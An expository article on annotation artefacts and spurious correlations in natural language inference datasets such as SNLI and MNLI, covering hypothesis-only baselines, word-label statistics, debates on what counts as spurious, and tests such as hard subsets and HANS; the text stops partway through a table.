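# Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets and the Effect of Training on Debiased, Generated Data

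## What natural language inference is and how its datasets were made

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one short text follows from another. A system receives a premise, which it takes as given, and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Researchers have used the task, also called recognising textual entailment, to test language understanding since the mid-2000s, because labelling arbitrary pairs correctly requires a grasp of quantity, negation, tense and reference, as well as everyday knowledge. For the two largest training datasets, hired workers wrote the hypotheses following instructions. Their wording contains clues to the label so strong that a classifier can often guess it from the hypothesis alone.

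*New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) defines the labels by what a reasonable person would conclude from the premise: that the hypothesis must be true (entailment), that it must be false (contradiction), or that the premise does not settle whether it is true (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) includes a real set of three hypotheses written for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

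| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Entailment | One woman and two men make three. |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Neutral | Quite possibly, but the premise gives no motive. |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Contradiction | Selling means taking money. |

Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of one sentence reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and another that a boat sank in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the label is neutral if there may have been two. Neither assumption works for all sentence pairs. If the sentences need not share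 an event, almost nothing except a broad universal claim can contradict another sentence. If they must share one, a sentence about somebody's lunch contradicts a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues addressed this by tying both sentences to a single photograph, so that a dog mentioned in both is the same dog.

### Two datasets, one protocol

That solution shaped the first large NLI dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Earlier collections were too small for neural networks. The recognising-textual-entailment challenges had fewer than a thousand examples each, and SICK, a partly machine-constructed set from 2014, had 4,500 for training. Bowman and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and showed each worker a caption from the Flickr30k image collection without the image. The worker then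 wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The original caption served as the premise and each new one as a hypothesis. The box in which the worker typed a hypothesis determined its label, so no separate labelling step was needed.

The team checked that label for about a tenth of the pairs. Four more workers each labeled the pair, and any label chosen by at least three of the five people became the gold label. About 98% of the checked pairs had such a majority, and in 91% the majority agreed with the author. The rest of the training data has only the author's label. The raw training set has 550,152 pairs. *SNLI*, a catalogue entry (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2024), lists 549,367, the number left after removing pairs without a majority.

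Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, acknowledged that captions describe visible scenes and leave out tense, timelines, opinions and beliefs. To address this, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI) with premises from ten sources, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission report. Its pairs can be much less visual. For example, "I am a lacto-vegetarian", followed by "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", is neutral. The protocol hardly changed, and a worker still read one line and wrote one sentence for each label.

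| | SNLI (2015) | MNLI (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Image captions | Ten genres, five of them in the training set |
| Training pairs | 550,152 | 392,702 |
| Workers | About 2,500 | 387 |
| Mean premise length | 14.1 words | 22.3 words |
| Individual labels that match the majority | 89.0% | 88.7% |

### What workers do with three empty boxes

Workers wrote an average of about 230 hypotheses each for SNLI and more than 1,100 each for MNLI. Someone who writes that many sentences to order will probably settle into routines, and the protocol did little to discourage this beyond a help page that warned SNLI's workers against reusing one sentence for many captions. Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artefacts and identify a set of routines for each label.

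Workers wrote entailed hypotheses by generalising. They replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors", or swapped an exact number for "some" or "at least". Sometimes they only deleted words. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Workers wrote neutral hypotheses by adding plausible details that the premise leaves open, such as an adjective, a cause or a purpose. These additions make neutral hypotheses longer, with a median of 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer.

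Denying the premise is about the easiest way to write a false sentence, so contradictions tend to contain negation. Román Jaimes (2025) later re-analyzed SNLI in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* and found the words "nobody is" 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, almost always labeled contradiction. Workers could also contradict many captions without negation. Sleeping rules out nearly any activity a caption might mention, and hypotheses containing "is sleeping" are labeled contradiction 86% of the time. The figure for "a cat" is 85%, most likely because so many of the photographs show dogs.

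These patterns can be rare and still predict the label. When Bowman tagged 100 SNLI test pairs by hand, only nine had a hypothesis made by inserting a phrase or modifier into the premise, but eight of the nine were neutral. Only one pair had an inserted negation. Negation is far more common in MNLI, but it is a weaker clue. Williams and colleagues found it in 31% of development pairs, and 48% of those were contradictions, compared with about a third if negation were unrelated to the label. They already suspected in 2017 that their models were using it. Each example can still be correct, since "animal" does follow from "dog". The problem is that a word appears with one label far more often than its meaning warrants.

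SNLI's instructions may have strengthened the spurious correlations. They illustrated the task with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The sample answer for entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of SNLI's entailments. The sample neutral answer used a purpose clause, with puppies running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the example likely primed the workers, but the evidence is limited to the resemblance between the example and what the workers wrote, because nobody collected a version of SNLI without the example.

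Some support comes from other tasks. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 benchmarks, mostly for question answering and none for NLI. On average, 73% of a benchmark's instruction examples shared one dominant wording, which also appeared in about 60% of what the workers then wrote. In a separate trial, ten graduate students wrote questions about how long events last. "How long" opened 68% of the questions when the instructions included examples and 38% when they did not. The difference is large, but the sample was very small.

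Priming cannot fully explain why workers used negation in NLI contradictions, because the guidelines' example of a contradiction, "The pets are sitting on a couch", has none. Having workers write in an empty box seems to matter more. Bowman and colleagues tested this in 2020 by having 19 professional annotators produce 8,500 training examples under each of several protocols. With empty boxes, 231 of the 255 hypotheses containing "never" were contradictions. When the boxes instead held an editable copy of the premise, the strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, and no equally strong link replaced it.

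### How models learn the task, and where they meet it

Since about 2018 the standard way to train an NLI model has been fine-tuning. A model first learns general patterns of language from a very large body of unlabelled text, and then continues training on labelled examples of the task. For NLI the usual choice is an encoder model such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa, which classifies text and does not write it. The encoder takes premise and hypothesis together as one input, and a final layer converts its internal representation into three probabilities, one per label. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

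$$-\log p(\text{correct label} \mid \text{premise}, \text{hypothesis}),$$

averaged over the training pairs. Nothing in this objective forces the model to use the premise. If "nobody" already makes contradiction almost certain, a model that responds to the word alone gets a low loss on that pair.

The approach succeeded by the usual measure, test accuracy. The results table on the Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* lists 78.2% for a 2015 classifier built on words and word pairs, and 93.1% for a 2021 system based on RoBERTa. *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models* (Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best accuracy on MNLI is above 92%, which is higher than the human level.

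Those encoders are old by the standards of 2026 but are still used, mainly to check what larger models write. The source document becomes the premise, the generated text becomes the hypothesis, and a low probability of entailment flags a possible fabrication. *HalluScan* (2026) does this claim by claim with a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI. Such models are attractive because they need little computing power. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran a 184-million-parameter DeBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI and two other datasets, on an ordinary laptop processor at about four checks a second. They measured how often it ranked a fabricated text as more suspect than a faithful one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.795 on answers to questions, 0.713 on dialogue and only 0.567 on summaries. Much of the weakness on summaries came from cutting the source short, and splitting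 the document into chunks raised the score to 0.683.

Such a score has limits that no training data can remove. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that a high score means the text agrees with its source, which may be wrong. The score can also miss what matters most to the reader. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of machine-written summaries of clinical trials, entailment scores had essentially no correlation (−0.058) with annotators' ratings for unsupported claims, the most common fault. Researchers are still building NLI datasets, now with spurious correlations in mind. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian culture, includes a check that models given only the hypothesis do no better than chance.

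### Does cleaner training data help elsewhere?

An in-distribution test uses held-out examples collected in the same way as the training data, and the accuracies above 90% all come from such tests. An out-of-distribution test uses examples collected or built differently, such as machine-written summaries of drug trials for a model trained on photo captions paired with workers' sentences. Learning the annotators' habits helps a model on an in-distribution test, because the test examples contain the same habits, but it may be useless or harmful on an out-of-distribution test.

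Early results already showed that NLI models score lower when they are trained on one dataset and tested on another. In 2015 Bowman and colleagues trained a small neural network on SNLI that scored 77.6% on SNLI's own test set and 46.7% on SICK. Two years later Williams and colleagues reported that ESIM, then among the best NLI models, scored 86.7% on SNLI when trained on SNLI and 60.7% when trained on MNLI. Artefacts are only one possible cause of such drops. Vocabulary and subject matter also differ between datasets, and so can the meaning of the labels. The SNLI-trained network labelled many of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions, possibly because the two projects had described the task differently to their workers.

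MNLI has a built-in test of generalisation across genres, but it does not show whether a model relies on artefacts. Its "matched" test set draws on the five training genres and its "mismatched" set on the other five. ESIM scored 72.3% and 72.1% respectively. The same pool of workers wrote hypotheses for the same three labels in every genre, so their writing habits appear in both sets. Detecting a model that relies on those habits requires a test designed to make them misleading, such as HANS, where guessing entailment from shared words fails.

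Removing the giveaway patterns from a model's training data might help it do better on data collected differently, but the first experiments with cleaner protocols were discouraging. In 2020, Bowman and colleagues fine-tuned models on edited premises. On an expert-written diagnostic set, these models scored lower than those trained on the empty-box data (a correlation with the correct labels of 0.355 against 0.405). They were also less useful as a starting point for eight other language tasks, averaging 69.6 against 72.2 with RoBERTa.

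Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, paired existing sentences automatically, by similarity or through translation, and paid workers only to label the pairs, not to write sentences. This yielded about twice as many examples for the same money. RoBERTa models trained on these pairs averaged between 48.7% and 53.8% over nine test sets, compared with 53.6% and 56.6% for two written datasets. The ranges overlap slightly, but the larger datasets brought no gain, and the researchers judged writing to be the best option known. Automatic pairing also introduced a new clue to the label. In the pairs from news text, entailed hypotheses shared 47% of their vocabulary with the premise and contradictions shared 22%, compared with 24% and 18% in the written news data.

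Neither experiment isolates the effect of the artefacts, because a new protocol changes what people write about as well as the words that reveal the label. Bowman and colleagues suspected that the open-ended prompt encouraged a creativity that made good training data, and that the artefacts were a tolerable side effect.

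## Measuring how far labels can be guessed without the inference

To clean a dataset, or to show that a new one is cleaner, researchers first need to measure how well its artefacts predict the labels. They usually begin by training a classifier on the hypothesis alone. They then look for the words and other surface features that explain its accuracy, and test which of those features are distributed too unevenly across the labels to be due to chance.

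### A classifier that never sees the premise

A hypothesis-only model is an ordinary text classifier trained on premise-hypothesis pairs with the premises removed. Researchers compare its test accuracy with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. If hypotheses carried no information about the label, the two accuracies would be about equal.

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched test set (baseline 35.4%) and 52.3% on the mismatched one (baseline 35.2%). Two other classifiers gave similar results.

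*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran the same check on ten datasets with a small recurrent neural network. The paper groups the datasets by where the hypotheses came from. In "elicited" datasets, workers wrote the hypotheses. In "judged" datasets, people only labelled pairs that came from existing text or automatic rules. In "recast" datasets, a program converted the annotations of another language task into premise-hypothesis pairs.

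| Dataset | Origin | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Majority baseline (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 69.00 | 34.28 | 34.72 |
| MNLI (matched development set) | Elicited | 55.52 | 35.45 | 20.07 |
| SciTail | Judged | 66.56 | 60.04 | 6.52 |
| JOCI | Judged | 62.61 | 57.26 | 5.35 |
| SICK | Judged | 56.87 | 56.87 | 0 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 85.27 | 85.27 | 0 |
| MPE | Judged | 42.40 | 42.40 | 0 |
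| SPR | Recast | 86.57 | 65.44 | 21.13 |
| FN+ | Recast | 61.11 | 57.48 | 3.63 |
| DPR | Recast | 49.95 | 49.95 | 0 |

The model beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. On the other four, it did no better than always predicting the most common label. The gain was by far the largest on SNLI, but it was slightly larger on SPR, whose hypotheses came from templates, than on MNLI. On SPR, the model even beat the best published system, 86.6% to 80.6%.

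Some of that gain comes from knowledge about the world rather than from an artefact in the usual sense. Many SPR hypotheses state that a participant in an event was sentient, and anyone can guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. A language system ought to have such knowledge, even if using it this way is not inference from a premise. The gain on FN+ seems to come from grammar. Its hypotheses are premises with one word swapped for a supposed paraphrase, and bad swaps produce ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". In samples of 50 hypotheses each, Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of those the model had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, against 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

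The score also depends on the classifier. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) reports 61.66% on MNLI with a T5 model, nearly eight points more than fastText, so the 2018 figures are best read as lower bounds. Its best hypothesis-only models beat the majority baseline by much less on other datasets, with margins of 10.5 points on RTE, a small dataset from the early textual-entailment challenges, and 7.4 points on WANLI, an NLI dataset from 2022.

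A hypothesis-only model cannot detect clues that depend on both the premise and the hypothesis, such as words they share, so a low score does not prove that a dataset is free of spurious correlations.

### Finding the words responsible

The simplest way to find the clues is to take each word $w$ and compute the share of its occurrences that come with label $l$:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}.$$

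Poliak and colleagues call a word a "give-away" if its share for one label is very high. Of the ten contradiction words they list for SNLI, "Nobody" has a share of 1.00 and three refer to sleep. In MPE, where the hypothesis-only model gained nothing, most of the listed words have shares between 0.5 and 0.67.

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

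$$\text{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}.$$

A value of zero means no association. A word that occurs only once always appears under a single label, so they first added 100 to the raw counts, which moves the values for rare words towards zero. Even the highest-scoring words are uncommon. Each of SNLI's top five for contradiction occurs in 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradictions, so fastText must use many different patterns to reach 67%.

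Phrases can predict labels better than single words. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed between them. In SNLI, the label is neutral 99.7% of the time when "tall human" appears. A classifier using only such patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI, above the 60.2% from one using only single words and close to the 67.2% they got from fastText.

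The clues are weaker in MNLI than in SNLI. Hypotheses that start with "nobody" are labeled contradiction 99.7% of the time in SNLI and 77.1% in MNLI. *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019) gives odds of 222 to 1 for SNLI's most informative two-word phrase, "nobody is", and 8 to 1 for MNLI's, "and never". *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) shows that hypotheses written by language models also contain words that give away the label.

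How well a feature predicts the label depends on how finely the features are divided. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) treated negation in SNLI as a single feature and found that it predicts contradiction 58.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. But one word in that category, "nobody", almost determines the label by itself.

Guessing a label from the hypothesis's length requires only a token count. About half of SNLI's hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Guessing from word overlap requires the premise too. Only 8.8% of SNLI's entailment hypotheses and 0.2% of the others consist entirely of words from the premise, so about 96% of the hypotheses that do are entailments.

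### The z-statistic

PMI has a weakness that Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, tried to fix. When all labels are equally common, $p(l)$ is a constant, and PMI ranks words by their share $p(l \mid w)$ alone. It takes no account of how many examples lie behind that share, which is why earlier work needed smoothing or a minimum frequency. Gardner and colleagues instead used a standard test for proportions:

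$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label, which is 1/3 for three labels. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation from $p_0$.

"Nobody" makes a good worked example. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted the SNLI training pairs that contain the word in either sentence and found 2,368 contradictions and 13 pairs with other labels. So $n = 2381$ and

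$$\hat p = \frac{2368}{2381} \approx 0.9945, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{\frac13 \cdot \frac23}{2381}} \approx 0.00966, \qquad z \approx \frac{0.9945 - 0.3333}{0.00966} \approx 68.4.$$

The share is 68 standard errors from where it should be. PMI would flag this word as well. The two measures part ways on words that are very common and only slightly skewed, as a comparison of "nobody" with three invented words shows (PMI in natural logarithms):

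| Word | Occurrences | Share with its main label | PMI | PMI after adding 100 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 2,381 | 99.5% | 1.09 | 1.02 | 68.4 |
| Invented, very rare | 5 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.03 | 3.2 |
| Invented, uncommon | 50 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.25 | 10.0 |
| Invented, very common | 100,000 | 36% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 17.9 |

Plain PMI ranks the very rare word above "nobody", though in a large vocabulary a word's five labels could easily match by chance. Smoothing corrects this, but the very common word's PMI stays near zero, even though its z is second only to that of "nobody".

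Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary. Some words will look skewed by chance in that many tests, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction). The resulting threshold is a z-score of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times reaches it when about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 35.7%.

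A very large number of words exceeded the threshold. "For" and "to" have the highest z-statistics for neutral, and "there" and "near" rank first and fifth for entailment. These words would hardly stand out in a PMI ranking, but "to" at least fits the known habit of using purpose clauses in neutral hypotheses.

A large z shows that a skew is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the skew is large. In a dataset with half a million pairs, almost any common word will exceed the significance threshold, so Serrano and colleagues left the most common function words out of their list. It therefore makes sense to read z together with the share. The statistic is also the basis of z-filtering, which rejects generated examples that contain the most skewed features.

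### Why more data from the same source does not help

Gardner and colleagues also give a simple model of how artefacts arise, based on rejection sampling. The task has two labels, 0 and 1, and a feature that would appear equally often with each if workers' habits had no effect. A worker thinks of an example at random. If it combines the feature with label 0, the worker discards it with probability $r$ and thinks of another. Any example not discarded goes into the dataset.

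Let $f$ be the probability that a freshly imagined example has the feature. An example with the feature and label 1 can enter the dataset at the first attempt, with probability $f/2$, or after a discard, which has probability $fr/2$ and starts the process again:

$$p(y, x) = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}\,p(y, x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(y, x) = \frac{f}{2 - fr}.$$

For the feature with either label, the surviving examples with label 0 add a further term:

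$$p(x) = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{f(1-r)}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}\,p(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(x) = \frac{f(2 - r)}{2 - fr}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

A count of 200 imagined examples with the feature confirms this. All 100 with label 1 survive, along with $100(1-r)$ of the other 100. Label 1's share of the surviving examples is therefore 1/2 with no discarding, 2/3 with $r = 0.5$, and 1 with $r = 1$. With three labels and the same discard rate for both disfavoured ones, the share is $1/(3 - 2r)$. By that formula, the share for "nobody" corresponds to a discard rate of about 99.7%, and the 36% share of the invented common word to a rate of only 11%.

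Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a first approximation to the result of many kinds of bias, and do not claim that workers think the way it describes.

The size of the dataset does not appear in $1/(2-r)$, so collecting more examples in the same way leaves the expected share where it was. What shrinks is the random scatter around it. Writing $p$ for $1/(2-r)$, the variance of the observed share is

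$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{1-r}{(2-r)^2\,n}.$$

(The paper prints the square of $(1-r)/(2-r)^2$, apparently a slip, but the argument needs only the $n$ in the denominator.) Suppose workers discard one in ten of the disfavoured examples. The share is then 52.6% instead of 50%. After 100 occurrences the expected z is 0.5, which looks like chance. After 10,000 it is 5.3, and after a million it is 53. The workers' habit is no stronger in the larger samples, but it is easier to detect, and a model has far more examples to learn it from.

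Gardner and colleagues found that, as the model predicts, many fewer words exceeded the threshold in a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI's training set than in the full set. Hiring more people is only a partial remedy, because individual habits can cancel out but habits that everyone picks up from the same instructions will not.

### What counts as spurious

These methods all find correlations, but researchers disagree about which ones to call spurious. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) identifies three meanings of the term. Some researchers use it for correlations that exist for no good reason, others use it for correlations that fail in new contexts, and Gardner and colleagues use it for every correlation between a single word and a label.

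Gardner and colleagues base this strict view on what they call a competency problem, a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label, so that $p(y \mid x_i)$ is uniform for every feature $x_i$. They argue that language understanding is such a task because context can overturn the contribution of any word. A film review containing "amazing" is probably positive because of how reviewers choose words, and a program that only has to sort reviews can reasonably use that correlation. A competent reader, however, knows that "amazing" can be negated or sarcastic and would not decide on that word alone, so a test of understanding has to remove the correlation.

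One difficulty is deciding whether the strict standard should cover only single words or also combinations of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a toy training set of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the set meets the strict standard. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Extending the standard to pairs of words, and then to longer combinations, would eventually leave nothing to learn, which is part of their case against balancing datasets at all.

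Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the strict view conflates two properties. A feature is informative if knowing it changes the odds of the label. A label is invariant to a feature if replacing that feature never changes the label when the rest of the text stays the same. Eisenstein uses restaurant reviews to show that neither property determines the other. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. "Pizza" is then informative, yet swapping it for "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" doesn't change the sentiment. Now suppose reviewers use negation exactly half the time, writing "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious", and "wasn't delicious" as often as "was disappointing". Neither the negation nor the adjective is informative by itself, but changing either one reverses the sentiment.

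Real writers are far less balanced, so almost every word is informative to some degree, and the strict standard cannot pick out the harmful cases. Eisenstein would focus on features like "pizza", which are informative even though the label is invariant to them, because another group of diners could easily have the opposite taste. Identifying these features takes knowledge of the task, since a z-statistic would be high for both "pizza" and "delicious".

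Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, apply a related distinction to NLI, using two probabilities from the study of causation:

$$\text{PN} = p\big(Y(X \neq x) \neq y \mid X = x,\, Y = y\big), \qquad \text{PS} = p\big(Y(X = x) = y \mid X \neq x,\, Y \neq y\big).$$

$Y(X = x)$ is the label an example would have if the feature $X$ had the value $x$. The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that an example would lose its label if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, and measure this as 1 − PS. Some spurious features also have a low PN and are irrelevant, such as a director's name in a film review. Others have a high PN, so they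 are needed to decide the label correctly but are not enough on their own.

Negation is a necessary feature. "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts "The differential will not grow", but if "not" is blanked out, the label is unknown until something fills the gap. Word overlap is similar. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing the shared word "paid" with "liked" in the second sentence makes the pair neutral. A good model has to use such features, and goes wrong only when it uses them without the rest of the pair. In NLI data, negation correlates with contradiction both because it helps to make contradictions and because workers used it too often, and the z-statistic measures the two effects combined.

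By this standard, even "cat" is relevant. If the premise is about a dog on a sofa, changing the hypothesis from "a cat is on the sofa" to "a dog is on the sofa" turns a contradiction into an entailment. Most single-word artefacts in NLI are probably like this, and a model that ignored the words altogether would be worse at the task.

The disagreement is narrower for NLI than the general argument suggests. Serrano and colleagues consider it relatively uncontroversial that one word should not predict an NLI label, because one cannot tell how two sentences relate just from knowing that "nobody" appears somewhere in the pair. One can accept that goal for the data and still want a model to read "nobody" correctly. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy, since a method that safely removes an irrelevant feature may do damage when the feature is necessary.

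### Whether trained models rely on the clues

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model could do well without the premise, but not that a model trained on whole pairs ignores it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that researchers had been too quick to assume that such models do. They compare the model to a person learning from examples that happen to contain giveaways. Without the premises, the person could only learn to cheat, but with them may still learn the task properly.

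To test this, they chose SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, which are the most likely to contain artefacts. They then rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, without changing the hypothesis. In one pair, the hypothesis describes a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, so the correct label is contradiction. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis would wrongly predict the old label. They edited 300 SNLI pairs, 50 for each possible change of label, and 300 examples from a related dataset.

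A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI gave the correct new label for 76% to 90% of the pairs in five of the six groups. In the remaining group, where neutral pairs became entailments, its accuracy was 42%. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, which overlooks that group. The average is about 73%, compared with 91% on the unedited test set. A bag-of-words model given both sentences scored 16%, so the edits had not introduced easy new clues. The experiment shows that the model does not ignore the premise, but the hypothesis could still influence its predictions considerably, so "they don't" in the title is stronger than the results justify.

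Tests on individual words do find such influence. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to an ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 lowest. The high-z words raised the model's probability for their label by more than the low-z words did, with a difference of 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues admit, and the effect in a full sentence may differ.

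Serrano and colleagues kept the sentences whole and split SNLI test pairs containing any of the most skewed words by whether the pair had the word's usual label. RoBERTa-large was more accurate on pairs with the usual label, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance was at most $2.3 \times 10^{-17}$. This is strong evidence of bias, but it doesn't measure how much the bias reduces accuracy.

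Elazar and colleagues tried to measure the reliance on a larger scale. They took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, and counted how often the model changed its label. Two unrelated sentences are almost always neutral, so a model that uses the premise should nearly always change its label. Twelve models trained on MNLI changed between 46.9% and 81.8% of their labels. Models trained on RTE, which has a much smaller hypothesis-only gain, changed at least 97%.

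However, the link with hypothesis-only scores is loose. Models trained on reading-comprehension data changed their answers more than 95% of the time, even though partial inputs from that data beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 points. Models mostly attended to the full input when partial inputs had only a small advantage over the baseline, but when the advantage was large, some models did and others did not.

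Swapping premises would not catch a model that predicts entailment from shared words, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. The method also fails on SNLI. When Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs by hand, only 70% were neutral, because many captions mention a man or a woman who could be the same person.

Elazar and colleagues also tested GPT-3, an older large language model, by putting labelled examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. With no MNLI examples, it changed 92.9% of its verdicts. With three examples for each label, it changed 62.0%, although its ordinary test accuracy rose. They suspect that GPT-3 may have seen the benchmark during training and memorised some of its labels, which would raise its accuracy on familiar pairs without helping it on the swapped ones.

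## Choosing test sets that expose reliance on artefacts

Pairing hypotheses with random premises can reveal that a model responds to artefacts, but it does not show how many errors those artefacts cause on properly labelled pairs. Researchers use two kinds of out-of-distribution test for that. A *shortcut test* consists of examples on which a known shortcut gives the wrong label. A *transfer test* is an NLI dataset that other people collected from other texts, without targeting a particular shortcut. A model can improve on shortcut tests without improving on transfer tests, so a claim that cleaner training data improves generalisation needs evidence from both.

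### Hard subsets

The cheapest shortcut test needs no new data. Gururangan and colleagues split each test set with their fastText hypothesis-only model, calling the examples it labelled correctly "easy" and the rest "hard". ESIM, trained on SNLI in the usual way, scored 85.8% on the full test set, 92.6% on the easy subset and 71.3% on the hard one. FastText got 67.0% of the test set right, so the parts should add up to

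$$0.670 \times 92.6 + 0.330 \times 71.3 \approx 85.6,$$

which is close to the reported 85.8. An easy share of 68% would match it exactly.

FastText scores zero on the hard subset by construction, so ESIM was clearly using more than the hypothesis. Still, ESIM's error rate was almost four times as high there as on the easy subset. Artefacts probably don't explain all of that difference, because the easy subset includes simple inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal", that a sound model would also get right. Also, the gap in ESIM's accuracy was wider on MNLI's matched test set, where the artefacts are weaker (86.2% on easy examples against 59.3% on hard ones).

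A hard subset also has its own artefacts. Contradictions containing "no" are mostly easy, so removing them leaves "no" mainly in examples with the other two labels. This favours a model that has overcorrected for the link between "no" and contradiction. In the extreme case, a system that always picked at random between the two labels fastText did not predict would score 50% on the hard subset and zero on the easy one. Papers should therefore report both scores.

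Liu and colleagues used a stricter rule in *HypoNLI*. They collected words and phrases that appear with a single label more than 80% of the time in SNLI, and counted an example as hard only if all such patterns in its hypothesis pointed to a wrong label. BERT scored 71.2% on this subset, compared with 80.3% on the fastText-based one. But the rule leaves only 327 SNLI pairs, so the margin of error is about 5 points either way, and a few bad labels could affect the score. One of the paper's examples, labelled entailment, pairs a premise about a bare-chested man with a hypothesis about "a gentleman with no chest hair". That label looks wrong, since a bare chest can be hairy.

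### HANS

Hard subsets selected using only the hypothesis miss any clue that depends on both sentences. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for three rules of thumb that rely on such clues. Each predicts entailment when the hypothesis reuses material from the premise.

| Heuristic | The premise is taken to entail | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
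|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

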